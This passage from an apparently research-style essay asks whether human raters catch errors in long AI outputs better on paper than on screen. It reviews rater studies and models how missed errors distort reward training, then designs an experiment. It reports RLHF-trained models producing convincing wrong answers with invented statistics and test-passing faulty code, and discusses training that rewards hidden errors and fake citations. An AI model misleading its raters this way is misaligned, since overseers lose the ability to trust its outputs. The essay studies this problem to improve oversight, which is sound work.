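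In a separate test of error detection, the researchers planted an error in each of 50 clauses, by changing a name or reversing the meaning, and mixed these with 50 correct clauses. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly. If all their mistakes were on clauses with planted errors, they missed 14% of those errors; otherwise they missed fewer.

Highlighting the relevant sentences in the source did not improve accuracy, which was 92% whether a program or the researchers chose the sentences. For the first five clauses, the program's highlights cut the median time per clause from 116 seconds to 85. After that, raters knew the source well enough not to need the highlights. In a questionnaire, four of five raters said they searched the source with Ctrl+F while judging, and the fifth did so for biomedical articles. The raters also found they had to read the whole source.

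People can therefore find most simple errors on a screen if they judge one clause at a time and have the source at hand. Whether they would find more on paper is unknown.

### Three minutes to check an answer about a story

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave raters much less time. A language model answered questions about a story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which option was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. To read a whole story in that time, a rater would have to read over 1,200 words a minute, about six times as fast as IBM's proofreaders. The freelancers had a reason to be careful, because they earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. They typically used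 the full three minutes.

In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The researchers compared the outputs of each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model or a simple stand-in for human judgement scored its answers:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
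|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model based on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, which the rater cited as a reason to agree. Other wrong answers quoted the story selectively or gave arguments that were coherent except for a subtle mistake about cause and effect. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the rater's three to five tests.

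Later work casts doubt on how much of this effect ordinary training would produce. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and reported serious faults. The software had cut the stories so short during training that the model lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, and the reward model had not seen the stories at all. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%.

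The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and used no human raters. The newer model also showed no sign of gaining reward at the expense of accuracy when the cuts were put back, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original team points out that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that real raters with limited time can't check a long source either.

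The criticism concerns how the models came to write convincing wrong answers, not how people judged them. Even before this training, raters with three minutes and a long source to check approved 41% to 47% of the wrong answers about stories. Random guessing would have approved half. After the training, when the arguments were more polished, raters approved more than half.

### Experts checking research reports

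Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested whether specialists with more time could do better on harder texts. They recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions on subjects they had published on, and three AI systems answered them with long reports. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The main test used 15 reports, which implies that only about five students contributed to it.

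A report could contain hundreds of claims, so the researchers selected about 40 from each for the students to check, favoring claims that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. The report appeared on the left of the screen, divided into sentences, with fields for a verdict and a short justification on the right. Students could jump from a claim to its place in the report, see how many claims remained, and return to a saved point after a break. They had to check each claim against the wider scientific literature, not just the sources the report cited.

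Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and full payment depended on passing hidden checks. The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert time, probably about two thirds of it in the first round. That is roughly 17 to 25 minutes per claim, depending on how many of those hours went to a separate set of computer science reports.

The hidden checks were 143 claims with known answers. Twenty-three were true and fairly easy to verify, and the other 120 each contained a planted error. One error swapped two citations, so each study got credit for the other's finding. Another changed the frequency of a resistance gene from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third called persistence the primary factor in language learners' listening scores, with little influence from motivation or age, when the study had found it to be one of several factors.

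The students judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly and got 56 wrong. Depending on how many of the 23 true claims they misjudged, they missed between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, or 28% to 47%, even though they were specialists, had plenty of time and knew about the hidden checks. Calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The students were evidently too trusting, although they could not have known that most of the hidden claims were false.

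When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and how they had made them, the students accepted 99.3% of the answers, so disagreement about the facts does not explain these results. But with 143 claims, the results have a margin of error of at least 8 points, or more if the five or so students differed much in skill.

A pilot study by Huang and colleagues suggests two reasons for the misses. Annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but did worse as the session went on. They were also slower and less accurate when a report fell slightly outside their specialty. For example, someone who worked on training language models struggled with a report on how such models retrieve documents. The study didn't compare screens with paper, so it doesn't show that reading on screen caused the decline over a session.

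Showing the students an AI system's verdict and reasons helped far more than any known effect of printing. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after they reviewed the first system's objections, and to 90.9% after they reviewed those of two stronger systems. In the first of these rounds, students accepted the system's correction on 32 of the 40 hidden claims that they had got wrong and it had got right. The system misled them on only four of the 23 that they had got right and it had got wrong. No group rechecked its answers without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

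### Misses in papers and code

Quality checks do not catch all such oversights. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) reports that 26 of 100 re-examined annotations of research papers were wrong even though they had passed a human quality check. Annotators had often overlooked fine details. Annotators can also see errors that aren't there. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers reviewed 108 passages that people had marked as problems and judged only 45.3% of the annotations correct.

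Some raters do not inspect everything they judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published papers, including AI-written reviews. One scientist said an AI's criticism of a paper's code seemed correct, but admitted to not having gone through all the code. That judgement may be right, but we don't know what a full reading would have found.

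Programmers face the same problem with code written by AI. They usually review it on a screen as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before accepting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level on changes made with AI, and to 46% on other changes. People were also typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review a change made with AI at all.

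Fewer comments suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but they do not show that more bugs get through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that programmers at a company submitted a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after changes labeled as AI-written than after other changes. But they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been busier overall. After adjustment, the difference in fixes was 0.3 points and could easily have been chance. The analysis could not establish whether a fix concerned the same code as the earlier change, so it would have missed a small difference.

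### Applying the reading research to ratings

Readers understood less on screen than on paper, and the gap was larger when the text was informational, when they had to scroll, and when their time was limited. Long model outputs are mostly informational, raters usually have to scroll, and some work under time limits. Low pay per item may have a similar effect to a time limit. Rating can also become routine, like the task that Sidi and colleagues presented as unimportant, on which participants did worse on screen.

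But the gaps found under these conditions can't be added together into one large effect. The studies with scrolling, time limits and informational texts overlap, so a sum would count some of the same differences twice. Some raters also work under better conditions. Huang and colleagues' students had no short time limit, and the hidden checks made each claim matter, so the main remaining concerns for them would be scrolling and the difficulty of the text.

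Other features of rating work should reduce any loss from reading on screen. Raters can return to the text while they judge it, which may narrow the gap in comprehension. They can also search it, as LongEval's raters did. Köpper's readers found as many surface errors on an ordinary laptop as on paper.

Raters can also use checking tools more easily on screen. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how much work a person would have sorting correct warnings from false ones.

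Many people also check AI outputs against other sources online. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three quarters of those asked about checking said they checked outputs at least some of the time, for example by comparing them with other online resources. These are self-reports, so they may overstate how often people check. A rater who checks online needs a screen anyway, and with a printed report would have to keep looking back and forth between the paper and the computer.

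Researchers have measured how much comprehension differs between screen and paper, how many errors raters miss on a screen, and how much it helps to show raters an AI system's objections. Nobody has measured whether raters would miss fewer errors on paper. The claim that they would is an inference from studies in which students answered questions about texts and proofreaders looked mostly for misspellings.

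The differences between the rating studies also suggest that the screen is not the main problem. Raters missed at most 14% of the planted errors in LongEval, at least 28% in DeepFact and over 40% of the wrong answers about stories in Wen and colleagues' study. All the raters worked on screens, so the medium can't explain these differences. LongEval's raters judged one clause at a time against a single source. The students in DeepFact had to search a whole field of research, and Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes and were shown a persuasive argument.

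Many of the errors that raters miss would look the same on paper, including invented statistics and wrong figures that nothing else in the report contradicts. Fluent wording is just as convincing in print. Paper may help mainly with contradictions between distant pages, but it is unknown how often raters have to find these.

### How missed errors affect training

Suppose that a rater compares two answers that are equally good except that one contains an error. A rater who sees the error picks the other answer, and one who misses it tosses a coin. If D is the detection rate, then:

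share of correct choices = D + (1 − D) ÷ 2

If raters detect an error 60% of the time, they choose correctly 80% of the time, because they guess correctly in half of the remaining 40% of cases. If the detection rate falls to 50%, they choose correctly 75% of the time. For semantic errors, Shibata and colleagues found detection rates of roughly 60% on paper and 50% on a tablet.

Developers usually train a reward model on such choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer:

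probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With enough comparisons, the difference in scores approaches the log-odds of a correct choice, which is the natural logarithm of correct choices divided by wrong ones. The log-odds are ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20), or 1.39, at the higher detection rate and ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or 1.10, at the lower one. The lower rate therefore reduces the reward for avoiding the error by about a fifth. The typical gap in proofreading experiments was closer to three percentage points than ten, and a fall in detection from 60% to 57% would reduce the log-odds only to about 1.30.

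The loss is fairly harmless if raters miss all kinds of errors equally often and the answers don't differ in other ways. The sound answer still wins most comparisons, so the reward model still learns to prefer it. If the share of errors raters catch falls from 60% to 50%, a developer can be as sure as before which answer is better by collecting about one and a half times as many comparisons.

Undervaluing accuracy matters more when accuracy competes with other qualities. Suppose an attractive layout is worth 1.2 on the same scale, and the reward model adds up the value of each quality. A plain, accurate answer then scores 0.19 higher than an attractive one with an error if accuracy is worth 1.39, but 0.10 lower if accuracy is worth 1.10. Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the lower value more precise.

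Missed errors do the most harm when some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose both answers contain an error, and raters notice one error 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. Raters who notice only one error reject that answer, and those who notice both or neither choose at random. If noticing one error doesn't affect the chance of noticing the other, the answer with the less visible error wins 80% of the comparisons. This gives a score difference of 1.39, as large as the reward for the error-free answer in the first example. Training on these choices would teach a model to replace obvious errors with hidden ones, even if it made just as many.

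A screen could add to this problem if it hides some errors more than others. Suppose that raters catch 90% of misspellings on both media, but catch 60% of contradictions between distant pages on paper and 50% when scrolling. An answer with such a contradiction would then beat one with a misspelling 65% of the time on paper and 70% on the screen. Raters would already reward the less visible error on paper, and would reward it slightly more on the screen.

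For other errors, whether raters read on screen or on paper makes no difference to the reward. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that is sourced from one that just looks sourced. Checking is expensive, and the usual preference collection skips it. A false citation looks just as convincing on paper, so a developer who wants to stop rewarding it has to pay raters to open the source.

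## An experiment that would test the question on model outputs

An experiment of ordinary size could measure whether raters catch more errors in long model outputs when they read them on paper. Raters would search long AI-written reports for planted errors. One group would read on paper, one on a screen that shows one fixed page at a time, and one on a screen that scrolls. Half of each group would have a time limit.

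### Three versions of the same report

Paper differs from an ordinary scrolling window in both medium and navigation, so if raters caught 60% of the errors on paper and 50% in the window, either difference could be responsible. The paged screen separates the two because it shows the same pages as the printout and uses the same display as the scrolling window. A gap between the paper and paged groups therefore comes from the medium, and a gap between the paged and scrolling groups comes from navigation.

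The comparison works only if the three versions match in every other respect. They need the same typeface, letter size, line breaks and line numbers, and the printout should be single-sided so that it also shows one page at a time. Search has to be turned off on screen because paper has no search function. A developer who wants to know how raters do with their usual tools could add a fourth group that scrolls and can search.

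A report of 4,000 words fills about ten pages and takes 20 minutes to read at the speed of IBM's proofreaders. A limit of 14 minutes would make most people hurry but still let many of them finish. Raters should know the limit beforehand, since Ackerman and Lauterman found a gap between screen and paper only when students knew the limit in advance. The researchers should also record how far each rater got, to separate errors on unread pages from errors that raters read but missed.

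Each rater would use only one medium, to avoid the extra effort that concerned Köpper. Raters would be randomly assigned to screen or paper within the same few weeks, to avoid the problem of recruiting the screen group later.

### Kinds of error and their positions

Each report would contain ten planted errors, or one every 400 words. This rate is much lower than in the proofreading experiments and closer to that of a model output that is mostly right.

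| Kind of error | Number | Example | What a rater needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 3 | "affect" in place of "effect" | the sentence itself |
| Factual | 3 | a trial with 300 patients becomes one with 3,000 | a fact sheet, printed for all groups |
| Cross-passage | 4 | 140 galaxies in the summary, 14 in the body | two parts of the report |

The first and last examples come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, for which Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers to test AI reviewers.

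The three kinds of error help identify the cause of any gap between raters who scroll and those who don't. If scrolling hurts because readers lose track of where things are, raters who scroll should mainly miss more cross-passage errors. If they miss more errors of every kind, poorer attention is a more likely explanation. To help test the first explanation, two of the four cross-passage errors should have both passages on one page, and the other two should have them at least five pages apart.

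Raters tire and may run out of time, so if most factual errors were near the end, they would seem harder to find than they are. Zubeldia and colleagues made three faulty copies of each paper and rotated the severity of the errors, so that each type of error appeared once at each level of severity. Rotating position in the same way would put every kind of error in the first, middle and last third of a report equally often. Eight reports with three copies each would need 240 planted errors, and about three raters in each condition would read each copy.

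### Planting the errors

Two projects from 2026 have planted errors in long reports written by research agents, the kind of text needed for this experiment. Huang and colleagues based their planted errors on mistakes they had seen models make, such as inventing a source, reversing cause and effect, or applying a finding too broadly. They edited real sentences, so they only had to confirm that each edit had introduced an error, which is much quicker than checking an unfamiliar claim.

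*Time to REFLECT* (2026) used a language model to make the edits, which had to be local, plausible and minimal so that length or style would not reveal them. Two people then checked that the edited text contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major error. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

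Cross-passage errors can be easy to create. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes find-and-replace edits that changed a number in the abstract so that it conflicted with the results. But one change can affect several passages, so in *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had a model list every passage that an inserted error affected. With such a list, a rater who points to either of the contradictory passages gets credit for finding the error.

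People need to check every planted error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used one model to write errors and another to filter out those that were trivial or not actually wrong. When they inspected 40 of the remaining errors by hand, 33 were valid, 2 were not errors and 5 were ambiguous. At that rate, about 40 of the 240 errors here would be unusable, and raters who rightly ignored them would lose marks. Litvak also found that the bottleneck was checking errors rather than planting them. If two people each spent ten minutes on every error, checking would take 80 person-hours.

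The errors must also be suitably difficult. Litvak's first set was so basic that AI systems found them too easily. Xi and colleagues discarded model-written errors if the same model judged them too easy or could find them again, which left only 7% of GPT-5's errors. But errors that are hard for a model may be easy for a person. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that model-written errors may be skewed toward mistakes that models notice. The experimenters should therefore use a pilot with human raters to choose which errors to keep, and have people write some of the errors. BUMP, a 2023 collection described in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), is a precedent, with 889 pairs of summaries that differ by one human-written error.

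It is much harder to make sure that the planted errors are the only ones. *Time to REFLECT* does not assume that its source texts were free of other errors. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each checked about 8,800 actions and claims from 20 research runs, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each item. Each run had about 286 claims, so checking the claims in eight such reports would take each person 6 to 13 hours. That is feasible, but Huang and colleagues found that a single difficult claim can take hours. The reports should therefore draw on a small, fixed set of sources, and the researchers should correct any mistakes they find before planting errors.

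Any mistakes that remain would be the same in all three conditions, so they would not favor one medium. They would make false alarms harder to count, though, because a rater who reports one has found a real error. Specialists who do not know which medium a rater used should therefore judge whether each reported error that was not planted is real.

### What raters record

Each rater would read two reports. For the first, they would only give an overall score out of ten, as in ordinary rating work, and would not be told about planted errors. Half would get a clean copy and half a faulty one, so comparing their scores would show how much the errors lower the score. If the errors lowered it by 1.5 points on paper but by 0.7 in a scrolling window, raters who scroll would be penalizing errors about half as much.

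For the second report, which always contains errors, raters would say aloud the line number of each error they notice and explain what is wrong. They would answer aloud on every medium so that differences between marking errors with a pen and with a mouse don't affect the results. Lucky guesses wouldn't count, because raters would have to explain each error. At the end, they would score this report out of ten too, to show whether people who notice more errors also give lower scores.

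Raters would also mark each reported error as certain, confident or uncertain, the scale Huang and colleagues used. If raters report fewer errors on a screen only because they are more cautious, they should mostly omit errors they would have marked uncertain, and d′ should stay about the same. Raters would also estimate how many errors they had missed, to show whether they notice any loss in detection.

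### The number of raters

Suppose that raters catch 60% of the errors on paper and 50% on a screen. Each planted error that a rater could report is one opportunity. If all opportunities were independent, each condition would need:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50)]² ÷ 0.10²

As before, 1.96 and 0.84 stand for the 5% threshold and 80% power. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p × (1 − p). The first square root uses the average rate of 55%, as if the medium made no difference, and the second uses the two separate rates. The bracket comes to 1.967 and its square to 3.87, so n is about 387.

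The opportunities are not independent, however, because a careful rater catches most errors and a careless one misses most. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from such differences between raters. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains how to adjust for it when researchers assign whole groups of students to a condition:

design effect = 1 + ICC × (m − 1)

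Here m is the number of errors per rater instead of the number of students in a group. According to *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials*, the adjustment is the same for yes-or-no outcomes. With ten errors per rater and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. Each condition needs 387 × 1.9, or 735 opportunities, which takes 74 raters. Three conditions need 222 raters. If each rater is paid $30 for a one-hour session, the total is about $6,700.

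The ICC of 0.1 is an assumption that the pilot should test. Most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 each condition would need 109 raters. Even with 20 errors per rater, each condition would still need 57 raters at an ICC of 0.1, and the reports would be less realistic.

There are also two reasons to recruit more than 74. First, the design has two main comparisons, between paper and the paged screen and between the paged screen and scrolling, and a stricter threshold of 2.5% for each would raise the number to about 90. Second, scrolling may reduce detection of only some errors. If it lowers detection by 10 points for the four cross-passage errors and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall rate falls by only 4 points. Detecting the 10-point loss on those four errors alone would require about 126 raters per condition.

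Testing whether a time limit changes the gap takes far more people. With 74 raters per medium, the gap between two media has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Half of those raters have a time limit, so the gap in each half is based on 37 raters per medium and has a standard error of about 5 points. The difference between the two gaps then has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, which is twice that of the overall gap. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps therefore takes four times as many raters, or 296 per medium, and detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 times as many, or 1,184. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

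The experiment would need fewer raters if each one searched one report without a time limit and then another with one. Differences in skill between raters would largely cancel out, and about 70 raters per medium could be enough to detect a 10-point change in the gap between screen and paper. But raters would be more tired during the timed report, and if screens tire people faster than paper does, that would look like an effect of haste.

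### How to interpret the results

These invented detection rates show the pattern that would support each conclusion:

| Conclusion | Time limit | Paper | Paged screen | Scrolling screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss due to the screen itself | with or without | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss due to scrolling | with or without | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Loss due to haste on screens | without | 60% | 60% | 60% |
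| | with | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| No loss of practical size | with or without | 60% | 59% | 59% |

The causes can also combine. Rates of 60%, 55% and 50% would suggest that the screen and scrolling each lower the rate by 5 percentage points, although 74 raters per condition would be too few to confirm either effect.

To conclude that screens cause haste, the researchers must show that the gap is larger with a time limit than without one. Finding a significant gap in one half of the experiment and a nonsignificant gap in the other is not enough, and the blog Data Colada describes drawing the conclusion from such a pattern as a very common mistake. If the time limit lowers detection equally on all three versions, raters need more time, and printing the reports would not help.

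A nonsignificant difference would not show that screens are harmless either, as the small proofreading experiments illustrate. Before they see the data, the researchers must choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are prepared to ignore. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* recommends two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, the first test checks whether the data rule out a loss of 5 points or more on screen, and the second checks whether they rule out a gain that large. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5.

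A five-point margin is defensible because, in the earlier example of two answers that differ only in one error, a fall in detection from 60% to 55% reduces the reward for avoiding the error by about a tenth. But 74 raters per condition are too few to test this margin. Even if both groups caught the same share of errors, the interval would extend almost 6 points in each direction. For an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the margin when there is no true difference, each condition needs about 313 raters, or 226 if only a loss on the screen matters and one of the tests is enough. A 10-point margin would need only 79 raters per condition, but a loss just under that limit would count as negligible even though it would reduce the reward by almost a fifth.
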